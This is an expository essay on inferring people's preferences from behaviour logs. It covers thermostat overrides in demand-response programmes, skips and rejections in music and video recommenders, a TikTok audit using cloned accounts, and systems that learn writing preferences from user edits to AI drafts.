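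### When the utility changes the temperature

Electricity companies want customers to use less power on hot afternoons, when demand peaks. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) describes *direct load control* as a way to manage demand. The utility adjusts its customers' thermostats remotely, and customers can usually override the change. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* reports that utilities may raise every customer's cooling setpoint by the same amount, 2 to 6 degrees, for hours. Overrides during these events should be clearer evidence of what people want than overrides on ordinary evenings, because the log shows exactly what the person was responding to.

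In *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (2021), Sarran, Gunay and colleagues studied 6,389 North American thermostats in the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the overall override rate was 12.9%. Other programmes have reported different rates. Kane and Sharma cite a Massachusetts pilot by the utility National Grid, in which 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour one.

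People had more time to override the longer event. If 10% of people drop out every three hours at a steady rate, about 25% will have dropped out after eight. Most of the difference could therefore come from the length of the event rather than from people disliking each hour of it more.

How a study counts overrides can matter just as much. Suppose a utility runs ten events for 100 households, and 30 of the households override once each. The study could correctly report an override rate of 30%, the share of households that overrode at least once, or 3%, the share of the 1,000 chances to override that households took.

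An override during an event may also have nothing to do with the event. If someone makes 0.9 manual changes a day, spread evenly over 16 waking hours, there is about a 16% chance of at least one in any three-hour period. The chance is probably lower in mid-afternoon, when many people are out. Kane and Sharma's homes also aren't the ones in the 2019 study. But a rate of 12.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people change their thermostats on comparable days with no event.

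Only some failed events involve a person objecting to a warm room. In *Beyond Automation*, Bourg, Godinez and colleagues (2026) ran 54 events in 63 Californian homes and sorted the thermostats' responses into categories. Some homes opted out partway through, though these opt-outs included changes that another smart-home system had made automatically. Some thermostats rejected the signal immediately, for example because they were in heating mode or switched off. Others never responded, usually because they had lost their Wi-Fi connection.

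People who opted out tended to set the temperature about a degree lower than it had been before the event. They may have been compensating for the heat they had just sat through. If the old setting had suited them, a system that took the new one as their ideal would be wrong by that degree.

The thermostats in these tests sometimes cooled the house before an event, which utilities often say makes the event more comfortable. Bourg and colleagues found slightly more opt-outs on those days. In interviews, participants said they noticed the heat more after the house was cooled, and one described an unusually large temperature swing, although the later warm setting was the same with or without the cooling. Comfort seems to depend partly on the earlier temperature, so an override at 78 degrees doesn't mean the person always dislikes 78. The sample was small, and only nine people gave interviews.

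People also grew tired of repeated messages. In one test, the researchers sent a new control signal every hour, so participants received up to seven notifications in a single control period. No thermostat completed all its signals on any test day, which the researchers attributed to notification fatigue and general dissatisfaction. If so, an override might mean only that the person wanted the notifications to stop, whatever they thought of the temperature.

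In the 2019 data, Sarran and colleagues found that the override rate depended particularly on how often people normally changed their settings, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and previous experience of such events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), which covers about 5,000 American households, also reports that past overrides predict future ones and that people in semi-detached houses generally override most. Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker (2024), in *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec*, separate "Average" from "Tolerant" occupants by the settings they prefer. An override from someone who adjusts the thermostat every day should therefore count for less than one from someone who rarely touches it.

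Override rates can also miss some resistance. Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events* that some users change their thermostats before an event begins, and that changes made before or during an event can cancel its effect completely. A count that starts with the event would leave out the early changes. Bourg and colleagues note that utilities also remove customers who often opt out. A programme's override rate can therefore fall because people who disliked it were removed.

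Even a low override rate can reduce how much direct load control helps the grid. *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title by combining recorded overrides with models of households and California's power system.

### Do people prefer comfort to savings?

Two sets of randomised trials appear to give opposite answers. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two trials with 1,385 households in California. The researchers offered about half of the households a free smart thermostat and followed everyone's energy use for up to 18 months. Engineering estimates predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. The researchers instead found a 0.09% fall in electricity use and a 1.70% rise in gas use, neither distinguishable from zero.

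They then examined logs from 372 of the homes with new thermostats. Almost everyone had programmed a schedule, and the average heating setting was 64 degrees, below the 68 that the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day, usually towards more heating or cooling. Brandon and colleagues conclude that the overrides undid the energy savings.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the missing savings, because the researchers randomised who got a thermostat, not who overrode it. The tenth of households with the most overrides used nearly a third more gas than the control group's average. But a family at home all winter with a new baby might both override more and use more gas. Brandon and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons as causal.

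Some of the biggest overrides in the data were planned. A few households programmed a setting of about 55 degrees every morning, which in effect turned the heating off, and then overrode it by more than 10 degrees when they got home. They left at a regular time but came back at different times, so they scheduled the drop and raised the temperature by hand. A system that read each override as a complaint about the schedule would wrongly conclude that these households were extremely dissatisfied.

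The other trial took place in Ontario, where electricity costs more at certain times of day. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) worked with ecobee to test a feature that raises the cooling setpoint when electricity is expensive. Ecobee encouraged the owners of 1,319 randomly chosen thermostats, out of 2,133 in the sample, to switch on a package that included the feature. Among people who activated it, the air conditioning ran for 7.3 fewer minutes per peak hour, a fall equal to 88% of the control group's average.

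Overrides were uncommon. Across the whole sample, including homes without the feature, people lowered the temperature by hand during peak hours on about 5% of summer days. The rate was 2.8% on cool days and over 6% on hot ones. When people with the feature overrode it, they cancelled roughly all of its savings while the override lasted. Few of them turned the feature off permanently, and Blonz and colleagues infer that customers will accept a little discomfort to save money.

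The studies' rates differ partly because they count different acts.

| Study | What it counts as an override | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kane and Sharma | Any manual change by someone living alone | 0.9 a day |
| Brandon and colleagues | A temporary departure from the user's own schedule | 1.7 a day |
| Blonz and colleagues | A change to a cooler setting between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a summer weekday | About 5% of days |
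| Sarran and colleagues | A change during a utility's event, typically three hours long | 12.9% |

Blonz and colleagues have good evidence that discomfort prompts many overrides. In their data, the gap between the actual temperature and the person's usual one widened quickly in the minutes before an override. Movement in the home also rose just beforehand, which suggests some people had come back to a warm house.

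The absence of overrides is harder to interpret. Two-thirds of the households had no measurable increase in discomfort, largely because nobody was home in the afternoon, so their lack of overrides doesn't show that they would accept a warmer room. The informative households are the third that were often at home and spent the day about half a degree further from their usual temperature. Even for them, "preferred" temperature means whatever they had set at the same hour in July, which assumes that the July settings were what they wanted.

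Most enrolled households (72%) also never changed their initial setting on the slider that controlled how aggressively the feature saved energy. The slider defaulted to 4 out of 5. Blonz and colleagues argue that this isn't just inertia, because the occasional overrides show that people could act when they wanted to. That argument is convincing for the temperature on a given afternoon, but less so for the slider, which takes a separate decision to change and which many people may have forgotten.

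The money at stake limits what we can infer from an override. The Ontario feature saved a household between 22 and 29 Canadian cents a day. If someone knew this and cancelled it for an afternoon, she showed that a cooler house was worth about a quarter of a dollar to her, but not that she would pay five dollars for it or that she cares little about saving energy in general. Most people don't know the price when they change the setting, so even this inference may be wrong.

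Most of the Californian households paid prices that didn't vary by time of day, so they had less to gain from shifting their use, which may explain part of the contrast between the trials. Their thrifty schedules and warmer overrides could also both be sincere, like the Sunday and Tuesday settings in an earlier section, because people set the schedule when they are thinking about the bill and override it when they are cold.

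Five participants told Yang and Newman that they preferred comfort to savings. Another noticed in his Nest's energy history that the air conditioner was running for ten or more hours a day. He raised the setting by one degree, which cut the running time to six or seven hours, and he was content to be less comfortable because it was his "conscious decision". Seeing the running time changed his choice, so his earlier setting had been a poor guide to what he would want if informed. Overrides show that people often choose comfort in the moment, but not whether they would still choose it if they saw how much it cost.

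### How little an untouched setting proves

Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, studied nine years of ecobee data from 1,263 Californian households. They classed 63.4% of the households as "Passive Default". These households used only the schedule names that came with the thermostat (Home, Sleep and Away). The group's settings showed no drift from year to year, and no detectable response even to the pandemic in 2020, when many people's days at home changed a lot.

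A system that counts each untouched day as approval would record thousands of approvals from each of these households. Méndez and colleagues list several possible explanations, including difficult installation, a confusing interface, a lack of feedback and satisfaction, and say their data can't distinguish between them. The pandemic is a reason to doubt that satisfaction explains everything, because a schedule designed for an empty house is unlikely to suit an occupied one equally well.

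There are also reasons to be cautious about the 63.4% figure. The researchers chose thermostats with the longest and most complete records, which may favour settled households. The group average could also stay steady while individuals moved their settings in opposite directions.

Households that keep the default names don't always keep the default temperatures. A second group of 40 households used the same three names but set their heating to about 65 degrees when at home, 60 when asleep and 58 when away. They ran their heating and cooling far less than the larger group. These were some of the most deliberate users in the sample, but someone who looked only at the names would have thought they had put little thought into their settings.

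The names people give their schedules can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from the temperature settings. Another 29.5% of households added their own schedules, with names such as "save power", "peak cost" and "beforesolar". In hours with solar-related names, the air conditioning ran for about five minutes longer than the researchers' model would otherwise predict. The names suggest that these households were cooling their homes in advance, while their solar panels were producing power. Without the names, the extra cooling would look like a preference for comfort over cost.

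Defaults also affect what an override means. An ecobee user can make a manual change last for two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change, or indefinitely. Blonz and colleagues note that the default is to hold it until the next scheduled change, so a user whose override is short may have just accepted the default rather than decided that the change should be temporary.

Méndez and colleagues recommend that manufacturers ship thermostats with default schedules that help the grid, which could reach about 2.2 million Californian households without having to persuade anyone. This would probably work because most of these people would leave the new schedule alone, as they left the old one. For the same reason, their keeping it would be weak evidence of what they prefer.

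### Households that disagree

Most homes have more than one occupant, and a thermostat usually can't identify who adjusted it. Suppose one person likes 68 degrees and another likes 72. If both adjust the dial whenever they pass it, a system that averages their changes will settle on 70, which neither of them chose. If the first person gives up and stops adjusting it, the log will contain only changes to 72, and the whole household will appear to prefer that temperature.

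Kane and Sharma repeated their analysis on all their homes, including those with several occupants, and the results barely changed, with the median time to a 2-degree change in the heating season rising from 28 minutes to 30. They conclude that social factors have little effect on how quickly people respond. The similar timing doesn't show that the occupants agreed, though, since two people can be equally quick to undo each other's settings. In a shared home, a manual change that replaces an earlier manual change may be one person correcting another.

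One of Yang and Newman's participants, a professor with a partner and two children, programmed the schedule himself so that the Nest wouldn't learn from his family. He thought they set the temperature unnecessarily high or low and often forgot to adjust it before going out. He may have been right about the waste, but the schedule reflected his own preferences.

His household may not be unusual. In 18 of the 19 homes, the person mainly in charge of the Nest was a man, usually the one who had wanted to buy it. Others in the household often used it like an ordinary thermostat, so some may not have realised that they were teaching it anything. In 15 homes, the researchers interviewed only the person in charge, so the others' views are missing, and the log recorded any overrides they made under the same name as that person's.

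## What does a skipped or rejected recommendation mean?

A recommender's log consists mostly of things people didn't do, whereas a thermostat log at least shows that someone changed a setting. Suppose a film service offers forty titles on its home page, and a subscriber watches one to the end. She never scrolls down to thirty of the others, reads eight titles and moves on, and gives up on one film after ten minutes. A list of completed films would omit all thirty-nine without showing these differences.

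Suppose a viewer passes over eight recommended titles, starts a film and abandons it, and never reaches another thirty titles. The thirty she never reached are no evidence about her taste. The eight she passed over are weak evidence, because she may like them all but have wanted something else that evening. Abandoning the film is stronger evidence, because she gave it the best chance, though she may just have fallen asleep. To tell these cases apart, a system has to record exposure (whether she saw a title) separately from what she chose.

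### Allowing for what people never saw

Many older recommenders had no record of exposure, so they treated everything a person hadn't chosen as weak evidence of dislike. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) set out the best-known version in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, using television viewing records. For each household and programme, they recorded a preference of 1 if the household had watched the programme and 0 if it hadn't. They also gave each of these values a confidence,

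$$c = 1 + \alpha r$$

where $r$ is the amount watched, with 1 for one complete viewing. They found that an $\alpha$ of about 40 worked well. One complete viewing therefore gets a confidence of 41, and an unwatched programme gets a confidence of 1. During training, a wrong prediction about the watched programme costs 41 times as much as an equally wrong one about the unwatched programme.

Each blank has little weight, but together the blanks can outweigh the programmes a household has watched. If a catalogue has 17,000 programmes and a household has watched 100 of them once each, the watched programmes have a total confidence of 4,100 and the unwatched ones 16,900. The method also gives the same confidence to a programme the household has never heard of as to one it rejects every week.

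Exposure is easier to estimate when a system shows its options in a list. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so they click more on whatever is there. Researchers call this *position bias*. A common model of it splits the chance of a click into two parts:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{person looks at that position}) \times P(\text{person clicks, having looked})$$

Only the second part reflects preference. *Inverse propensity weighting* recovers it by dividing each click by the *propensity*, the chance that the person looked. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2017) used this method to train search engines from clicks.

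Suppose a service shows song A at the top of a list and song B in fifth place, 1,000 times each. People look at the top place 90% of the time and at the fifth place 30% of the time. Song A gets 270 clicks and song B gets 150, so 30% of the people who looked at A clicked on it, compared with 50% for B. To correct for position, each click on A counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each click on B counts as 1/0.3, or 3.33. The weighted totals are 300 for A and 500 for B.

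This comparison depends on the propensities. If people looked at fifth place 60% of the time, B's weighted total would be only 250 and A would be the better song. Joachims and colleagues estimated propensities by sometimes swapping the top result with a lower one. The results are equally good on average before and after the swap, so a change in their click rate must come from the position.

Even with correct propensities, the method has limits. If people look at a position only 1% of the time, a single accidental click there counts as 100 clicks. A song the service never shows has a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for the missing evidence. People may also click the top result because they trust the ranking, and the simple model would count those clicks as evidence of preference.

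Randomising what people see gives exact propensities, at least for what the system presented. The Spotify release that Brost and colleagues describe includes sessions in which the shuffle function picked every track with equal probability, which Spotify's normal shuffle doesn't do. Listeners on shuffle expect some randomness, so this does little to worsen their experience. But weighting whole sequences of songs is impractical. Any particular run of five different songs from a 50-song playlist has about a one in 254 million chance of occurring, so the log would almost never contain the run being evaluated, and that run would get an enormous weight if it did appear.

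### When people skip songs

Exposure is less of a problem for skipped songs, because a person who presses "next" has usually heard at least a moment of the song. *The Skipping Behavior of Users of Music Streaming Services* (Montecchio, Roy and Pachet, 2019) reports that Spotify listeners skip a quarter of all streamed songs within five seconds and play only about half to the end. A 2014 analysis had found this, and a sample from August 2018 confirmed it.

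Montecchio and colleagues then studied *skip profiles*, which show how many people leave a song at each moment. They collected over 3 billion skips of 100 popular songs and left out the first five seconds, when most skipping happens. Each song had its own profile, which changed little from day to day from two weeks after release. The researchers tested this by using a song's profile from one day to search for its profiles from other days. The search scored 0.886, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.014. The same test across countries scored 0.939.

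The peaks in these profiles tend to come about 3.5 seconds after a song moves to a new section, such as from verse to chorus. *The universality of skipping behaviours on music streaming platforms* (Donier, 2020) modelled skips as delayed reactions to these changes. The reactions followed much the same time course in six genres, for free and paying listeners, and whether or not Spotify had recommended the song. People also skip more near the end of a song, where many songs have a long fade-out or silence.

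The exact moment of a skip therefore depends a lot on the song. If a listener leaves a track at the start of the second chorus, where thousands of others also leave, the timing is weak evidence about her in particular. A skip during the final fade-out is barely a rejection. But the profiles combine many listeners' skips, so they can't show whether the people who left at the chorus disliked the song, were tired of it or had to stop listening.

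Skipping also depends on how the song started. Brost and colleagues found that listeners were least likely to skip a song when they had let the previous one finish, even compared with songs they had picked themselves. This is perhaps because people who let the music run are often not paying much attention. That inattention also makes a completed song weak evidence of liking, especially on something like a sleep playlist.

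Meggetto, Revie and colleagues (2023), in *Why People Skip Music?*, trained a model on the Spotify sessions to predict skips. Its prediction for the first track it was tested on in each session was correct 77.3% of the time. Without information about how each track had started, accuracy fell to 47.9%. Removing all 28 features that described the track, such as key and length, did not change accuracy.

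Listeners in these data skipped about half of all tracks, so the reduced model's 47.9% is slightly worse than random guessing. This suggests that the model trained badly and that the drop exaggerates the importance of the missing information. The data also didn't identify listeners across sessions. A model with no record of whether someone likes fast songs will gain little from data on a song's tempo, so the second result doesn't show that people skip regardless of the music.

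A skip is weaker evidence of dislike when it comes in a run of skips. Suppose a listener is looking for one song and skips 90% of the songs she dislikes and 80% of those she likes. Another listener is cooking dinner and skips 50% of the songs he dislikes and 5% of those he likes. If each is equally likely to like or dislike a song beforehand, a skip should raise the probability of dislike to 53% for her and 91% for him.

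Hunting also raises the average skip rate, because someone who skips quickly gets through more tracks in an hour and so adds more entries to the log. The Spotify release leaves out sessions of fewer than ten tracks, and Brost and colleagues found more skipping in longer sessions. The skip rate in these data is therefore probably higher than in Spotify listening generally.

### Why people skip songs they like

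The most direct comparison between skips and stated dislikes comes from Pandora, an internet radio service where listeners can skip a song or give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization*, Mei, Bembom and Ehmann (2024) trained a model to predict which songs people would like from a history of all three signals. The model learns a list of numbers to represent each type of signal. The *cosine similarity* of two such lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Skips were much closer to thumbs-down (0.82) than to thumbs-up (0.16).

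So the model had learned to use skips much as it used thumbs-down, but not identically. The number describes the model, not the listeners, and may not hold for other services. On another music service, Piki, the same method gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down a similarity of 0.39, although they are supposed to be opposites.

One reason skips differ from dislikes, according to Mei and colleagues, is that a listener may give a song a thumbs-up and later skip it because the station has played it too often. Meggetto and colleagues add that people may skip a favourite they have just heard somewhere else. Context matters too. A listener may enjoy a jazz ballad at dinner but not at the gym, and Pandora lets listeners like a song on one station and reject it on another.

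In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues, 2021), 40 people recruited on Reddit described how they deal with recommendations. One refreshed YouTube's suggestions when they didn't suit that day's mood, even if they had suited it a couple of days earlier. Others blamed odd recommendations on accidental clicks or on relatives who shared their account. Some skipped items deliberately to influence later recommendations. One person skipped unwanted news videos and then picked "the direct opposite", so that the system would learn to offer MSNBC instead of Fox News. That skip is much better evidence of a lasting preference than a skip made out of boredom, but the two would look the same in the log.

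Most participants said they ignored recommendations they didn't want. The participants were Reddit users, who probably know more about technology than most people, so the share of the general public that ignores unwanted recommendations may be larger. People therefore commonly do nothing in response to bad recommendations as well as acceptable ones.

Explicit feedback can also be ambiguous. A Pandora listener told Ghori and colleagues that a band disappeared from the playlist after the listener gave a thumbs-down to its cover of a song. Pandora had a separate option for rejecting only the track, but the listener had trouble finding it. A misread thumbs-down is also harder to discover than a misread skip. A skipped song can come up again, and the listener may play it to the end, but Pandora generally doesn't repeat a song after a thumbs-down.

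### Using skips to train recommenders

Despite these ambiguities, skips are useful for training. The Pandora data contained about 13 skips for every thumbs-down, and 32% of users had skips but no thumbs-up. A model that accepts only positive feedback has no feedback to use for those users.

Skips and thumbs-down also give a model examples of what a person doesn't like, which it needs to learn what she does like. Engineers often use random items from the catalogue instead. Mei and colleagues found this too easy, because their model could distinguish a liked song from a random one more than 99% of the time, usually because the random song came from an unrelated genre. A radio station has to choose between similar songs, which is harder, so the researchers tested the model on pairs of songs from the same station, one that the listener had liked and one that she had rejected. Training with real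 rejections instead of random songs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

They also tried drawing many random songs and using the one the model scored highest as a negative example. This helped with up to about 1,000 songs but made the model worse beyond that, probably because the highest-scoring song was then often one the listener would have liked but had never heard. This is the exposure problem again, and it is a good reason to prefer songs that people actually skipped.

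Short-video apps have even more skips to learn from, because they play one video after another and most viewers respond only by watching or swiping. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou, a large Chinese video app. The system counts any view under three seconds as negative. A view is positive if it lasts longer than half of other people's views of the same video, and more strongly positive if it lasts longer than 60% of them. Comparing views of the same video avoids rewarding a video just for being long.

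The system attaches these labels to each video in a person's history and uses the history to predict how she would respond to a new video. It then combines the predictions into one score, with a negative weight on the chance that she will swipe away within three seconds.

Pan and colleagues tested this for a week on 5% of Kuaishou's users, comparing the new system with a version that lacked the labelled history. Active users rose by 0.055%, and use of the button for seeing fewer similar videos fell by 0.251%. Answers to a satisfaction questionnaire also improved, although some of the figures differ between the paper's text and its table. These changes are tiny, but 0.055% of users is still a lot of people on an app this size.

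The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from skips, because the comparison version lacked the positive labels as well as the negative one. The three-second rule will also mislabel some swipes, such as when a viewer gets a joke in two seconds and moves on happily. A system designed to avoid early swipes may also favour videos with a gripping first three seconds, whether or not people are glad they watched them.

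Recommenders typically predict a person's next click from a list of things she has clicked on, bought or finished. In *Beyond Positive Signals*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Tencent replaced half of that list with things she had recently skipped or ignored. They kept the list the same length, ordered it by time and labelled each entry positive or negative. They also added a component that adjusts each entry's influence according to the item under consideration, so a skipped cooking video can matter more for another cooking video than for a football clip.

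They tried this with five kinds of model on two Kuaishou datasets and one Tencent advertising dataset. They measured *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one. The mixed histories improved AUC in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.9% to 9.6%. For one model, AUC on Kuaishou data rose from 0.846 to 0.885. Lengthening that model's positive-only history from 100 items to 500 had raised it by only 0.001.

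When Cheng and colleagues kept the same items but assigned the positive and negative labels at random, the models did much worse than with no negative items at all, so the labels had to be right. Using random items from the catalogue as negatives also worked worse than using none on the two data sets with millions of items. Recent skips helped more than older ones, which fits the idea that many skips reflect a passing mood. In the advertising data, the gains were largest for people with at most one recorded positive action, because their ignored adverts were almost the only evidence about them.

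This is strong evidence that skips help to predict behaviour, but weaker evidence that they reveal dislike. All the tests used past data, and the models had to predict the same kind of behaviour they learned from. In one of the Kuaishou data sets, a view counted as positive only if it lasted at least twice the length of the video. If all other views counted as negative, as the published totals suggest, someone who watched a video once from start to finish was recorded as rejecting it. A model trained on these labels can predict replays very well without learning who enjoyed the video.

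### An audit of TikTok with cloned accounts

These studies examine how well a company can predict people from their skips. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines how TikTok's recommendations change when a user skips videos or presses "Not Interested". Differences between two real users' recommendations could come from their different histories, so the researchers created accounts with identical histories and then made them behave differently.

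Researchers ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded what it sent to TikTok's servers as an account watched videos. They then cloned the account by sending the same records from new accounts that had never played the videos. To check that this worked, they compared the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for an account interested in cooking, four clones of it, and three fresh accounts. The clones had about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than the fresh accounts.

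In each experiment, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest after 0.2 to 2 seconds. A language model used the videos' descriptions and hashtags to decide which were on topic, and agreed with human raters about 94% to 96% of the time. By the end, 44.5% of the feed in the cooking experiment was about cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 44.5% and 1.5% for sports betting, and 38% and 1.5% for fitness.

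The first test of negative signals used six clones of a cooking account. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped every video, and two pressed "Not Interested" on each cooking video. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts with no history.

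The accounts that pressed "Not Interested" had first watched each cooking video, which would normally count in the topic's favour, but the button outweighed that. The accounts that skipped gave a vaguer signal than most real users would, because they skipped videos on every subject. Nothing in their behaviour singled out cooking, so TikTok may have been responding to the end of their interest rather than to dislike. Someone who skipped cooking videos but watched others might see cooking disappear faster.

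Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. For the first 200 videos of each run, two clones skipped and two used the button. For the next 200, one clone from each pair went back to watching the topic while the other carried on as before. The researchers counted the topic as having returned if the clone that went back to watching it saw significantly more of it than the other clone in its pair.

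| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The "Not Interested" button worked better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and there was no significant difference in the other 5. The topic returned in 11 runs after skipping and in 5 after pressing the button.

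The button's effect may have lasted longer partly because accounts had fewer chances to undo it. An account can resume watching cooking videos only if TikTok shows it some. At the rates in the first test, an account that had skipped would get about 32 cooking videos in the next 200, while one that had used the button would get about 10.

Kaplan and colleagues call the return of a topic a "relapse", but whether it is a mistake depends on the person. Someone who gave up cooking videos during a diet and now enjoys them again would want them back. Someone trying to stop gambling might watch a betting video in a weak moment and wish TikTok had ignored it (a later section covers this kind of inconsistency). The simulated accounts had no wishes, so the experiment can't distinguish these cases. It does show that a period of watching can outweigh as many as 200 videos' worth of earlier objections.

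Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that could change the numbers. They never liked, shared or commented on a video or followed anyone, and they didn't take up a new interest in place of the old one. They also objected to every video on the topic, which takes more persistence than most people have. TikTok puts "Not Interested" in the share menu or behind a long press, so many users may never find it. As in the thermostat example, the extra effort should make a press stronger evidence than a swipe, but TikTok will receive far fewer presses.

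Some TikTok users say the button doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues point out that this is compatible with their results, because a large reduction may still be smaller than a user expects. At 4.75%, about one video in 21 is still on the topic. A user recovering from an eating disorder who presses the button on every fitness video and still sees one every few minutes has good reason to think TikTok has ignored her.

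## What can a system learn from edits to AI drafts?

An edited draft shows both what the writer rejected and what they wanted instead, while a skipped song shows only that the listener didn't want it. Inferring the writer's preferences is still difficult because one edited draft usually contains several changes, and the writer may have had a different reason for each.

Suppose an assistant drafts this email: "Dear Priya, I hope this finds you well. I am writing to confirm our meeting on Tuesday at 3 p.m. We will discuss the budget, the new hire and the office move." The user makes at least four edits, changing it to "Hi Priya, just confirming our meeting on Thursday at 2 p.m.", followed by a bulleted list of the three topics.

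| Edit | Why she made it | What the assistant could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 p.m. to 2 p.m. | Her calendar has the meeting at 2, and the assistant misread it | To read the calendar correctly |
| "Dear Priya, I hope this finds you well" to "Hi Priya" | She finds the original too stiff for a colleague | To write less formally to Priya, and perhaps to other colleagues |
| A sentence to a list | She likes agendas as lists | To put agendas in lists |
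| Tuesday to Thursday | Priya moved the meeting in a phone call | Nothing about how to write from the information it had |

The change to Thursday is an *ungrounded edit*, one that adds information the assistant didn't have when it wrote the draft. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) calls each change an *atomic edit*, the smallest piece of rewriting that comes from a single intention. The log contains only the two texts, so a system has to guess the intentions.

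Systems learn from edits in two main ways. Some describe the user's apparent preference in words and add the description to later prompts. Others retrain the model on the edited drafts.

### Putting the preference into words

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework for the first approach. In each round, the assistant infers a description of what the user likes and writes a draft that follows it. The user then edits the draft. PRELUDE scores each round by the *edit distance*, the smallest number of word fragments one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. The aim is to keep the total edit distance low over many rounds.

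Their algorithm, CIPHER, works in four steps.

1. It finds the past requests most similar to the new one, usually one or five of them.
2. If there are several, a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description.
3. The assistant writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
4. If the user changes the draft substantially, a language model infers the preference that best explains her edits, and CIPHER stores it with the request. If she changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

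After the email to Priya, CIPHER might store "informal, agendas as lists". It would retrieve this for the next email to a colleague but, if the matching works, not for a letter to a landlord.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 documents for each task and GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the type of document, which the assistant had to infer. For example, the user wanted bullet points in summaries of Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The best versions of CIPHER reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that was given the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%.

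Two simpler methods learned a single description for all types of document. On summaries, they led to at least 20% more editing than no learning, probably because the assistant was following the wrong preference for most documents. CIPHER sometimes mixed up document types too. For example, its description for research abstracts included bullet points, which the simulated user hadn't wanted there.

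*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) added three steps. It writes a new draft from the preference it has inferred, compares the draft with the user's own text, and revises the preference up to three times if they differ. It splits compound preferences into parts, so that one mistake doesn't spoil the rest. It then tests each part against earlier examples of the user's writing. A language model scores every example from −2 (strongly contradicts the preference) to +2 (strongly confirms it), and PREDICT drops any part that averages below 0.25 over at least two examples. A supposed liking for Thursdays would probably fail this test, because most of the user's other emails would be neutral about it.

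PREDICT scored 41 points higher than CIPHER on a scale where 0 means writing with no preferences and 100 means writing with the true ones. A basic version that worked like CIPHER but used PREDICT's prompts was already about 31 points ahead of CIPHER, based on its published scores, so most of PREDICT's lead didn't come from the three checks.

For emails, showing the model only examples of the user's past writing worked as well as giving it PREDICT's written descriptions of the user's preferences. For summaries, the examples worked better. They helped most with structure, such as writing in the style of a screenplay, which is hard to describe briefly. PREDICT did better on tone, such as being "sharply critical". Using both worked best. A written description therefore loses some of what an edited text shows, but the user can read and correct it.

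Some newer systems make more use of that advantage. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps to organise seminars and turns its user's edits and decisions into written rules and email templates. In its worked example, an organiser changes the date format in one invitation, and the next draft uses the new format. When he allows one speaker to present over Zoom, the system adds a rule that allows it for others who ask. He may have meant to make an exception only for her, but he can see the rule and change it. Ten people tried the system over two days and became more comfortable handing tasks to it, though they still wanted control in uncertain cases.

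### Real users and simulated ones

GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated the users in the main tests of CIPHER and PREDICT. Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit some of CIPHER's summaries, and the three left 60% unchanged. But the researchers had told them which preferences to apply, so this tested whether CIPHER had followed a known preference, not whether it could discover one from people's edits.

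*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports similar experiments with simulated users and real people. Both groups revised AI summaries for a particular audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One assistant saw up to five earlier pairs of original and edited summaries, another kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third did not learn from edits.

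With simulated users, both learning methods needed only one edited summary to beat the assistant that learned nothing, and then stopped improving. With real people, the assistant that saw earlier pairs didn't improve significantly over ten summaries. The assistant with the running list did improve significantly, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou distrust that improvement and conclude that neither method was worth the extra computation.

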